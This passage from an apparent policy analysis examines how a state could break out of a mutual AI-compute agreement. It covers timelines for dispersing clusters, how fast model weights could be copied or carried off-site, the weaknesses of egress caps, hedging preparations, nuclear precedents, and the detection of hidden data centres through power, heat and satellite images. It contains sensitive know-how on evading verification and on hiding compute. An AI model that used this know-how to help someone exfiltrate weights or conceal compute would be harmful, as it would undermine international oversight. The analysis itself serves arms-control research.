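A laboratory without such software could start from published papers. The compression method behind Covenant-72B was published in August 2025, and the run was under way by December. That suggests the method can be put to use within four months, but several of the same people worked on both and had experience with smaller runs. A laboratory new to the method might take longer, although having far more engineers could offset that.

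| Step | Software ready | Software not ready | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and debug the software | None | 1–4 months | Guess, based on Covenant-72B |
| Trial runs and tuning | 2–5 days | 1–2 months | Guess |
| Copy a trillion-weight model to each site | 4–44 hours | 4–44 hours | Calculated for 1 gigabit and 100 megabits a second |
| Restart and check | 1–3 days | 1–3 days | Guess |
| Total | 3–10 days | 2–6 months | |

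The copying times assume 16 bits per weight and a separate connection for each site. The training text is not a large obstacle either, because fifteen trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes and each of 49 sites needs only its own share, which fits on one drive.

Engineers can write the software for multi-site training while other crews prepare buildings and move chips. If the buildings are ready and the move takes three to nine weeks, a state with working software would lose only a few days at the end. Without it, the state could have all its chips in place and still wait months to pretrain on them, although the chips could run existing models in the meantime.

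### More people who know

Dispersal also takes more staff. Germany's dispersed aircraft plants needed about 20 per cent more workers, and a scattered cluster would also need more staff for repairs. At the failure rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 training, a site with 2,048 chips would have one interruption a day. Software can deal with many of these. Parshall allows for one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips, or about one every three days at a site of this size.

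Every site would therefore need a technician nearby, as well as guards, electricians and someone to run the building. At ten people per site, which is a guess, 49 sites would need about 500 people. If each person independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the project in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39 per cent. With 50 people it would be 5 per cent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and a state that can threaten people's families may well face a lower risk. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not against states.

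The number of people involved matters much less in an open breakout, because the rival already knows about it. The state would still benefit from software that keeps running when a site is lost, which is why Rahman recommends that inspectors visit suspected sites at the same time. Each site normally holds a complete copy of the model, so a single site that escaped would preserve the training progress from all the sites up to their last exchange.

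## Copying model weights out of reach

Moving, burying or dividing a large cluster takes weeks at best, but copying a model trained on it takes minutes or hours because the model is a file. The copy preserves the results of training at almost no cost, though its holder still needs chips to use it.

### How long a copy takes

The time depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

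copying time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ bandwidth in bits per second.

A model with 2 trillion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. A connection of 25 gigabits per second transfers that in about 11 minutes.

Published models suggest that this size is realistic. The largest, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the company's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. DeepSeek's largest model had 1.6 trillion in July 2026, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. File size depends as much on the precision of the weights as on their number, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 4-bit weights for the previous version.

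| What the state copies | Size | 25 gigabits a second | 1 gigabit a second | 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, 8 bits a weight | 2 TB | 11 minutes | 4.4 hours | 44 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 bits a weight | 1.4 TB | 7.5 minutes | 3.1 hours | 31 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 16 bits a weight | 5.6 TB | 30 minutes | 12 hours | 5 days |
| Example model with its training state | 24 TB | 2.1 hours | 2.2 days | 22 days |

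These times are calculated on the assumption that the copy has the whole connection to itself, and they double at half the speed. The last row is for a state that wants to resume an interrupted training run exactly where it stopped. For each weight, training software usually stores running averages and a more precise copy of the weight, which together take about 12 bytes. A state could instead restart from the weights alone, probably with a temporary loss of quality.

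Carrying a drive by hand is also fast. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. If it reads and writes a gigabyte a second, filling it takes 33 minutes and emptying it takes another 33. With an hour's drive by car, the whole transfer takes just over two hours, which is faster than sending the data over a 1-gigabit connection. Carrying the drive on a 15-hour flight to another continent is still faster than using a 100-megabit connection.

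### What the copy is worth without chips

Saved weights preserve the results of training and can be a good base for more. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3. Instead of repeating the pretraining, it started from K3's 2.8 trillion weights and put much more computing power into the later stages, chiefly reinforcement learning. The model's score on a combined index of tests rose from about 44 to 55, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). A state with saved weights but no chips could not have made that improvement.

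Running a single copy takes few chips, and memory sets the minimum. The 2-terabyte example would exactly fill 25 H100s, so 32 would leave some memory for running the model. Newer chips hold more. Eight of Nvidia's B300s have about 2.3 terabytes in total, and Dell lists a B300 server as suitable for K3. Compressed to 2.5 bits a weight, as in *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, K3 would take up about 875 gigabytes and fit on eight older H200s, though compression this heavy usually reduces quality somewhat. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* gives 64 chips as the recommended minimum for efficient service.

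A thousand AI workers need fewer than a thousand times as many chips as one. A chip has to read weights from memory to produce each token, but it can use one reading for many conversations at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that, in theory, one 72-chip rack running a trillion-weight model could handle about 870 short conversations at once before adding more stopped raising its output.

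Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* offers a way to convert computing capacity into labour. It estimates that OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025. It divides that total by the number of tokens equivalent to one person's working day, which it estimates from human thinking speed and the tokens GPT-5 needs for timed software tasks. The result is about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to 300 million. These are equivalent to human workers only on tasks the model can already do.

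| What the state wants to run | Chips needed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 32 H100s | 8 newer chips to 64 or more |
| A thousand workers | About 70 H100-equivalents | One copy's minimum to 1,200 |
| A million workers | About 70,000 H100-equivalents | 1,600 to 1.2 million |

As a partial check, the other Epoch AI calculation implies that a million simultaneous conversations, each at 35 tokens a second, would need 6,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (roughly 15,000 H100-equivalents) if the conversations were short and 240,000 (roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents) if they were very long. An AI researcher would do long tasks, so the higher figures are probably more relevant to a breakout. The speed of each copy also matters. AI 2027 forecasts a million copies each thinking at 50 times human speed, which would do far more than a million ordinary workers.

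A thousand workers would therefore fit in a rack or a few racks, while a million would need most of the 100,000 H100-equivalent cluster and about 70 megawatts. Training a successor would be harder. On Parshall's assumptions, the cluster would take two and a half months to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's, and about two years for one ten times larger. The 70 H100-equivalents that serve a thousand workers would take about 300 years to do the smaller run.

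A state with a copy of the weights and one rack of chips can consult its best model, write software with it and perhaps plan military operations. That counts as breakout if it was the state's goal, but a state that needed a much better model to overpower its rival has only kept its progress and still has to find the chips to continue. Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories employ around 10,000 people in total, and its central estimate is that 700 H100-equivalents could supply as many AI workers. Those workers would not fully make up for the shortage, because they would have almost no chips to run experiments on.

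A state could run its saved model on chips from outside the original programme. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that a large share of AI computing power lies outside the top developers, so the state might use machines that had been doing ordinary commercial work. Under MACD, it could also use its chips in cold storage. The United States would have about ten times as many of these as China, so the same saved model would be much more useful to the United States.

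### Backups, allies and embassies

The copying time may not matter, because a copy may already exist. Any careful company keeps backups of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, some of them in another building in case of fire. People also make copies for convenience. *Security*, a FAR.AI talk on protecting data centres and weights, mentions that developers sometimes still store weights on their researchers' own hardware. Unless an agreement bans such copies, a state can already have its model safely elsewhere on the day it breaks the agreement, without having done anything its rival could object to.

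A government could keep a backup abroad for the same reason. Estonia already copies important state databases to servers in Luxembourg, which a 2017 treaty protects much like an embassy. A government could also store a drive in an actual embassy, since it needs no special room and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations forbids the host country's police to enter without permission. Running the model there would be harder. An embassy might find power for one rack, but it could not supply 70 megawatts without attracting notice.

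An ally with its own data centres could store the model and run it. The ally would gain a leading AI system, so the owner would have to trust it not to use the model for its own ends or bargain over its return. The owner could encrypt the model so that the ally can't read it, but then the ally couldn't run it in an emergency unless the owner's government survived to release the key. An ally's involvement would also make any response by the rival much harder, since attacking the copy could mean attacking a country that has broken no agreement.

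Destroying data centres leaves copies of the weights elsewhere intact, and the rival can't be sure how many there are. Inspectors who lost track of 440 kilograms of Iran's enriched uranium at least knew what to look for. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a check of the declared site would find nothing missing. The rival also has to find every copy. If there are five, and it has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is invented and seems generous to the rival.

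The copy's value depends on what happens to other developers. If both sides lose their data centres, the saved model stays near the frontier for as long as rebuilding takes, and Forethought worries about this head start. If other developers carry on, the copy soon falls behind. Published models also limit its advantage. Anyone has been able to run Kimi K3.1 Pro independently since its release in November 2026, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports, so a secret copy helps only as far as it outperforms that model.

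### Code and methods

A state would want to save its research along with the weights. Ten million lines of code at 50 bytes a line come to half a gigabyte, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in four seconds. Records of which experiments failed might be as valuable as the code, and they are small too. The 60 terabytes of training text for a large run would take more than five days at the same speed, but a state could copy it long before any breach.

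Weights hold a fixed level of capability, but better methods get more out of whatever chips survive. If a new method halves the computing power needed for a given result, 50,000 surviving chips can do the work of 100,000. Methods can be released along with weights. Moonshot AI published K3's weights with a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

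Plan A weakens this advantage by requiring companies to publish their new algorithms, so the rival has most of them too. But the scenario also forbids algorithms that officials judge too dangerous, and Forethought points out that a defector could start using these at once. Forethought suggests favouring methods that work only at large scale, and designing official software and hardware so closely around each other that the software runs badly on a secret project's chips. Both ideas would make a stolen or smuggled method less useful, but nobody knows whether research would produce such methods.

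### Limits on copying

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, points out that weights can leave a building over its network connection or on a physical device. Most proposals for keeping them in start with the network. An egress cap limits how much data can leave a site in a given time. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, the appeal is that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

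The cap can't be lower than the output that customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* guesses that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size, so a cap at that level would delay a thief by only a day. But text compresses much better than weights do, so compressing the output would allow a lower cap. At 100 gigabytes a day, copying out the weights in the 2-terabyte example would take 20 days.

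Companies have begun to use such caps against thieves. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes preliminary controls, introduced in 2025, that can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that weights are leaving. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose much stricter controls in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard meant to withstand attacks from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Each store of weights would stay within a single facility, behind a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth, and larger transfers would have to go on encrypted storage devices. Two people would have to authorise critical operations on the model.

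A mutual exposure agreement could adopt similar limits. Inspectors might verify the cap, keep a register of storage devices and witness authorised transfers. The best reason to do this is that copying would take weeks instead of minutes, which could exceed the rival's detection time. It also needn't be expensive, since companies have their own reasons to protect their models. A rule that kept weights at one site would also hinder dispersal, because training across sites depends on exchanging large updates. Thiergart and colleagues warn that their limits might make such training impossible, which would be an advantage for this kind of agreement, though a drawback for companies.

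The objection to these controls is that they assume an honest owner. Anthropic wants its cap to work, whereas a state planning a breakout would want it to fail and controls the building, the staff and the network. The same problem affects limits on the links between chips inside a data centre. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports a test of such limits on a cluster of four chips. A limit of one megabyte a second allowed a model to answer requests but made training impractically slow. The same limit on a site's outside connection would make a 2-terabyte copy take 23 days. But the verifier needs proof that the monitoring covers every link and that nobody has altered the readings. Even in honest use, loading the model onto the chips broke the limit.

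Caps and registers also can't cover copies made before they took effect, so they would have to be in place before a model was trained. They are no use against an open breakout, in which the state stops obeying the cap and needs only minutes or hours to finish copying. Research code is so small that a cap loose enough for ordinary business would barely delay copying it.

Limits on copying are therefore useful mainly for future models and secret breaches, and a rival would be unwise to rely on them. Limits on chips would still constrain a state that had put a copy of the weights out of reach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities and give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips in those facilities.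 A group of chips just under that limit might run one compressed copy of a leading model, but it would need about 1,300 years to repeat Grok 4's training.

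## Preparations that shorten a later breakout

A backup copy of the weights is the cheapest way to prepare for a breakout, and it usually breaks no rule. A state can also do much of the slower work while keeping to the agreement. It can dig halls, connect power and store chips, leaving only a short final step if it decides to break out. This is called hedging, a term from nuclear policy. The political scientist Ariel Levite defined it in 2002 as keeping a workable option to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly, within several weeks to a few years. A hedging state may not have decided whether to break out, so even a rival with excellent spies might find no plan to do so.

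### What a state can finish early

Digging takes the longest. A state with finished underground halls saves the 7 to 12 months that roads, tunnels, excavation and floors would take. Such halls have many civil uses, and some are on the market. Morningstar's *Why Smart Money Is Pivoting From Tech Chips to Power Infrastructure*, a promotional release, advertises a Cold War missile-defence complex in North Dakota with about 21,000 square metres of bunker. That is twice the floor space a 100-megawatt cluster needs. But the site has only 3 megawatts of power, which could grow to 30 within six months, according to the release.

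A spare power connection saves at least three months, and several years where the grid has no spare capacity. Companies already acquire spare connections for business reasons. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes reserving land, power and empty building shells for future AI sites. Generators are even easier to justify, because data centres need them for power cuts. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

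Stored containers and chillers save up to five months of factory work, but a data centre also needs other equipment. When the crypto company DMG looked into buying 10 megawatts of prefabricated data centres, the price excluded batteries, backup generators, medium-voltage power distribution and computers, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Crypto firm DMG looks to buy 10MW of prefab modular data centers*.

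Reserve chips save three to nine weeks if they are already in racks at the destination. They also let the state avoid the most visible part of a breakout, since no lorries leave a declared site and the declared cluster keeps running.

Tested software for training across many sites saves two to six months, and ordinary commercial training is a good way to practise using it. In December 2025 China switched on a research network that links 40 cities and reportedly reaches 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from a vendor's blog post, Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. Even if it is too high, the project gives engineers the fibre and experience that a dispersed programme would need. Placing the model weights in advance saves only minutes or days, which matters mostly in an open breakout.

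### One timeline, worked twice

Suppose a state wants to move 200,000 H100-equivalents into two new underground sites, half in each, and train one model across both. Each site has its own crews, so the two follow the same schedule. The durations below fall within the ranges given earlier for digging, fitting out and moving, except for the 270 days to get a grid connection, transformers and chillers, which is a guess.

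| Step | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Roads and entrances | Days 0–45 | Already done |
| Access tunnels | Days 45–120 | Already done |
| Halls | Days 120–240 | Already done |
| Rock support and floors | Days 240–285 | Already done |
| Grid connection, transformers, chillers | Days 0–270, during the digging | Already done |
| Fitting out | Days 285–385 | Already done |
| Software for two-site training | Days 0–120, during the digging | Already tested |
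| Moving and connecting racks | Days 385–423 | Days 0–38 |
| Loading the model and restarting | Days 423–430 | Days 38–45 |

Preparation cuts the breakout time from 430 days to 45. The hypothetical rival in the opening example needs 70 days to detect a violation and act, so it would act almost a year before an unprepared breakout was complete, but 25 days after a prepared one was.

For the unprepared state, the critical path (the chain of steps that sets the finishing date) runs through the digging, the fitting out and the move. The power equipment arrives 15 days before the halls are ready for it, and the software is finished about 300 days before anyone needs it, so neither causes delay.

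Preparing only one slow step saves little time. If the state had dug the halls in advance but not arranged power, crews would still have to wait until day 270 to fit them out, and the breakout would take 415 days. Arranging only the power would save no time. With both ready, the breakout would take 145 days.

The software matters only once everything else is ready. If the prepared state had neglected it, the racks would be running by day 38 but could not train together until after day 120, and the breakout would take 127 days instead of 45. If the halls already contained reserve chips, crews would only have to fill the coolant loops, test the machines and load the model. That might take two weeks, though this too is a guess.

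### Iran's breakout time, 2015 to 2025

Iran is the best-documented case of a shrinking breakout time. Inspectors weighed its uranium and counted its centrifuges for years, so analysts could calculate how each change affected breakout time. Breakout here means having 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in weapons-grade form. That is about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent.

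Before the 2015 agreement, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The negotiators set limits to extend it to a year, which they thought would leave time to notice a violation and respond. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and could enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them, all an old model called the IR-1. It could keep up to 203 kilograms of enriched uranium, at no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power-reactor fuel.

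The year follows from the arithmetic of enrichment. Engineers count the effort in separative work units:

work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in them. An IR-1 does about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550.

| Uranium at the start | Work left for one bomb | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
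|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 5,360 units | 14 months |
| Natural uranium plus the permitted 203 kg | 4,420 units | 12 months |
| About 840 kg at 3.67% | 1,460 units | 4 months |
| About 160 kg at 20% | 260 units | 3 weeks |
| About 50 kg at 60% | 60 units | 5 days |

These calculated times leave out the work of rearranging the centrifuges, and they assume that Iran discards richer waste when it starts with richer uranium. The last enrichment steps are short because most of the effort goes into removing the first atoms of uranium-238, the more common isotope. Natural uranium has about 140 of them for every atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent has four, and uranium enriched to 60 per cent has fewer than one.

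The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded the permitted stockpile in July 2019. It began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. It also installed better centrifuges, including the IR-6, which does five or six times the work of an IR-1. American officials' estimates of Iran's breakout time fell to three or four months by early 2021 and to about 12 days by February 2023.

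The larger stockpile, higher enrichment and better machines all shortened breakout time, but enrichment probably mattered most. With enough 60 per cent uranium, even the old centrifuges that the agreement allowed would have needed only days. Similarly, once an underground hall has power and cooling running, nearly all the slow work is done.

Iran's one-year breakout time would not have lasted even if everyone had kept the agreement. President Obama said in 2015 that it could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years, as the limits expired and Iran brought in better centrifuges. Being close to a bomb also did not keep Iran safe, since Israel attacked in June 2025, when Iran had no known stock of weapons-grade uranium.

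### Japan's unused option

Japan has had enough material for nuclear weapons for decades but has never built one. At the end of 2024 it held about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium domestically and about 36 tonnes more in Britain and France. Inspectors assume that one bomb takes 8 kilograms, so the domestic stock would be enough for more than a thousand. Because Japan has no known weapon design, estimates of how long it would need to build a first bomb range from six months to several years. Japan publishes the size of its stock every year, admits inspectors, and promised in 2018 not to let the total grow.

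Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) calls this insurance hedging, in which a state keeps the option of building a bomb in case its ally stops protecting it. Stopping short of a bomb is also common. About thirty countries had at some time built a plant or laboratory that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, according to a dataset by Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach (2015), but only ten countries have ever built a bomb.

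A state can also use its closeness to a nuclear weapon as bargaining leverage. Tristan Volpe argues in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that this works best when the state is close enough to make a convincing threat to build one, but not so close that others doubt its promise to stop.

Japan's case offers limited reassurance because the United States, the country most able to stop Japan from building a bomb, also protects it, and the two have long trusted each other. The parties to a mutual exposure agreement would be rivals, as Iran and the United States were, and each would probably plan for the shortest breakout the other could manage.

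### Chips in cold storage

Plan A lets both sides keep, as a hedge, a very large stock of chips that mutual destruction would not affect. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique, calls them "cold storage", which suggests switched-off chips in a warehouse. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo instead describes sparing any data centre built before the deal. Such a site could still have its power and cooling, so it could be running again far sooner than chips in a warehouse.

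If the reserves were about as large as the scenario's world stock at the start of 2029, Davidson's shares would give the United States 160 million H100-equivalents, China 16 million and all other countries 24 million. Even China's share would be 32 times as large as the secret project under the dam. Running that share would take 16 gigawatts at the example cluster's rate of power use, and without that power the stored chips would not give China a quick breakout.

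Plan A treats the exemption as insurance in case the agreement collapses. Astral Codex Ten cites the short life of the Iran deal as a reason to get what one wants from an AI agreement within a decade or two. If the agreement does collapse, Kokotajlo wants things to "return to the pre-deal status quo", as he says in the interview extracts published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). His co-author Thomas Larsen says in Reserve's *Buying Into the Singularity* that a failed deal should leave the world at least as well off as having had no deal. A reserve also makes signing easier, because neither government has to risk ending up with no AI chips.

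The insurance would be incomplete, though, because destroying the new data centres removes the extra chips but not what researchers learned while the deal lasted. Kokotajlo himself says nobody can really uninvent an algorithm. The race would restart with the old number of chips but better methods.

The exemption can also give the United States a head start if the deal collapses. While the deal lasts, the exempt reserves matter less and less, because the new data centres soon dwarf them. But if the two sides destroyed each other's new data centres, the reserves would be almost all the compute left, and the American reserves are much larger. An American government that cared most about its lead over China might therefore welcome a collapse. Davidson also concludes that China would hesitate to destroy American data centres even after an American violation, because doing so would leave China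 further behind.

In an exchange with Kokotajlo, a critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario argues the opposite, that China could gain by setting off the destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. Both arguments could be right, since one concerns the computing power left for AI research and the other concerns damage to the whole economy. In either case, one side might have a reason to end the deal that is unrelated to a dangerous AI project.

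Reserve chips can be kept within the rival's reach. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, would gather chips into declared sites where inspectors could confirm that they were switched off and where other parties could destroy them more easily if a country kept violating the treaty. The Iran agreement similarly put the 13,000 or so centrifuges that Iran removed into storage at Natanz under inspectors' watch. Storage did not prevent Iran from putting some of them back to work after the deal failed, but inspectors knew where the machines were and how many Iran had.

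Not building the chips would be safer still, as Kokotajlo accepts when he discusses Davidson's proposal to ban new data centres and let software improve instead. If such a deal broke down, both countries could resume building, but construction would take a long time, whereas idle chips need only power and cooling.

### Which preparations an agreement could limit

Honest companies also buy almost everything a hedging state needs. American technology giants will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so a spare substation would hardly stand out. Negotiators could not solve the problem by limiting only facilities meant for AI. Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner, has agreed to supply AMD with data centres that could reach 2.5 gigawatts (The Next Web, *Core Scientific pivots to AMD with 2.5GW AI data-centre pact*). A limit on spare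 power for AI would therefore have to cover bitcoin mines, and perhaps aluminium smelters as well.

Chips are the easiest to cap. Few companies make them, they have no important use besides computing, and inspectors can count and seal them. Scher and colleagues propose tracking chips to verify limits on training, and the same records could cover chips held in reserve. The owner's main objection would be that declaring a reserve makes it a target.

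Software for training across several sites is the hardest preparation to limit. Companies already train this way and a ban would make them stop, while a state could develop the method on a small cluster without anyone noticing. Copies of weights are nearly as hard to limit once they exist. A cautious rival would therefore calculate breakout time as if the state already had both the software and the copies.

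No government would agree to stop digging mines, subways and hydroelectric stations, but one might declare its large underground halls and accept a cap on the electricity supplied to them. At the example cluster's power use per chip, a 5-megawatt cap would allow about 5,000 H100-equivalents. The state could also declare mobile turbines, large chiller orders and any new power connection above, say, 10 megawatts, and give the reason for each. Some of the reasons would be false, but inspectors could question implausible ones, such as a document archive that needs 100 megawatts.

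An agreement would not have to stop every preparation. In the worked timeline, a state that had done everything except arrange power and fit out its halls would still need 415 days. An effective cap on power to underground sites could therefore preserve most of the original breakout time, even if the state had finished its tunnels, software and copies. The Iran agreement similarly allowed enrichment but limited the stockpile and the machines so that a breakout would still take a year.

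A state could put its halls beside a smelter or inside a hydroelectric station, where the electricity already has a legitimate use, and switch that power to the chips when they arrive on the day of the breakout. The 270 days would then shrink to the time it takes to connect a few cables and transformers. A cap on only the power supplied to the halls would not cover this, so inspectors would also have to check how much power large users nearby could give up.

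## Power and heat as signs of hidden compute

However well a state prepares, a running AI site uses electricity and gives off heat, and a rival can look for both. The rival can also count the world's chips and recruit people who know about the project. Researchers have published a fair amount on which sites these methods can detect, but much less on how long the search would take.

### Where 100 megawatts goes

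Chips do no mechanical work, so nearly all the electricity they use ends up as heat, which has to leave the building as fast as the power comes in. The amount of water or air needed to carry it away is

flow = power ÷ (density × specific heat × temperature rise).

A 100-megawatt site cooled by river water needs 2.4 cubic metres a second if the water warms by 10°C. This would warm a river flowing at 100 cubic metres a second by about a quarter of a degree. Air carries far less heat than the same volume of water, so fans would have to move about 8,300 cubic metres a second for the same temperature rise. Cooling towers need less water than river cooling because evaporation absorbs so much heat. They would evaporate about 3,600 cubic metres a day, roughly the household use of a town of 25,000 people. A 10-megawatt site would need a tenth as much water or air.

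Ordinary satellite photographs show the cooling equipment of AI data centres. These data centres give off so much heat that the equipment extends outside, usually around the edge of the building or on the roof, according to TechSpot.

Thermal sensors measure how warm a surface is. Two American Landsat satellites together pass over each place every eight days, and their thermal pixels are 100 metres across. Ten megawatts released inside one pixel is 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as the midday sun delivers. But much of the heat leaves as rising warm or damp air, which the sensor mostly misses. Thermal images are therefore probably better for confirming that a known site is running than for searching a whole country.

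Grid records show how much electricity each customer uses and when. A utility would know about a 100-megawatt customer, and the load would be unusually steady day and night. But the rival would have to get those records from the state it suspects.

### Satellites and the 10-megawatt line

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect unconcealed data centres above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs a large chiller plant or cooling towers, which usually serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

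A cooling tower alone wouldn't identify a data centre, because three per cent of several million buildings is well over 100,000. An analyst would look for a row of tall towers on the ground beside a small building. A one-megawatt site wouldn't show this clue, because it can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets. A 100-kilowatt site needs only ordinary air conditioning.

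The 10-megawatt threshold rests largely on one small test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier that detects data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

That is weak evidence for a sharp size limit. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites can't be detected, since a classifier that finds half of them would still miss four in a row about once in 16 tries. The program's success at recognising data centres doesn't show how often it would mistake other buildings for them. The United States has 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would give analysts 5,900 places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure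 depends on a single analysis, and think intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Deliberate concealment makes the result much less certain. The same researchers think nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They expect a site at the top of that range to be difficult to hide, but they are not fully confident in ruling it out.

Recognising a data centre in a photograph is easier than knowing where to look. Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits and company statements, and buys new images of sites it wants to follow. A secret project would leave fewer permits and statements to find. Epoch AI accepts in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that it will miss some obscure sites, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power. The Federation of American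 Scientists warns that public lists of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy. A search of public sources could therefore miss a 50-megawatt site that analysts would recognise in a photograph.

Once analysts find a site, they can estimate its size only roughly. Epoch AI estimates power from the visible cooling equipment, and the true cooling capacity can be half or twice its estimate, depending on fan speed. Computing power per megawatt also varies. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the Omaha campus has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of computing equipment, and should have 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Ten megawatts there would then run about 23,000 H100-equivalents, up from 8,400.

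Other sensors help once a site is under suspicion. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need access to the country's airspace. Instruments on the ground can pick up vibration from cooling machinery, even at an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat ground sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search.

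### Small sites on the grid

In a November 2026 study, Parshall asks whether grid records could reveal sites too small for satellites to detect. He starts with 16 H100s, the largest group that the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. Housed in two eight-chip servers, they draw about 16 kilowatts in practice. Cooling adds about 60 per cent, for a total of 26 kilowatts, or as much as 20 American households use. That is 1.6 kilowatts per chip, although the H100 is rated at 0.7. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* similarly puts a data centre's total power at roughly twice that of its chips.

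A home with 26 kilowatts of constant load would stand out, so Parshall considers only commercial and industrial customers. About 943,000 American commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, but few draw power as steadily as AI chips do. Most shops and offices are busy by day and quiet at night, and their average load is about half their peak. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged over 50 kilowatts, only six averaged above 90 per cent of their peak in a typical month. If a 16-chip site has its own meter, an analyst can therefore find it by comparing the average and peak load on its electricity bill.

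Utilities have already found many hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 97 megawatts, which is almost exactly what the 550-rack cluster needs. Parshall estimates that there were some 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, narrowed down where the thefts were by comparing the power entering each part of its network with the power its meters recorded coming out. It eventually cut thefts by more than 80 per cent. But BC Hydro was still publishing progress reports on its new meters in 2016, so this precedent shows that a utility can find small loads, but not that it can do so quickly.

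Grid records are much less useful when the chips share a meter with a large factory or hospital. Parshall assumes the host's average load has to be at least five times the hidden site's, because the extra load would be noticeable at a smaller host. The United States has about 235,000 possible hosts for a 16-chip site but fewer than a thousand for a 2,048-chip site, which draws 3.3 megawatts. In these cases the records only give inspectors a list of places they have to visit.

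Parshall then works out how many visits it would take to catch a training run of 10²⁷ operations. He gives the run two years because, under a treaty that slows research, a longer one would be overtaken by a later run with better chips and methods. At today's rate of progress that limit would be about four and a half months. Finishing in two years takes about 20,000 H100s:

10²⁷ operations ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 40% utilisation × 740 days) ≈ 19,800 chips.

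Together they would draw 32 megawatts, more than three times the satellite threshold. Parshall takes that threshold from Koopmanschap and Barten, so his paper is not independent evidence for it. Splitting the run among smaller sites puts each one below the threshold but gives inspectors more targets. The following rates of random inspection would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site within two years.

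| Size of the run (operations) | 16-chip sites, visits a year | 2,048-chip sites, visits a year | Small sites that may be inside much larger hosts, visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
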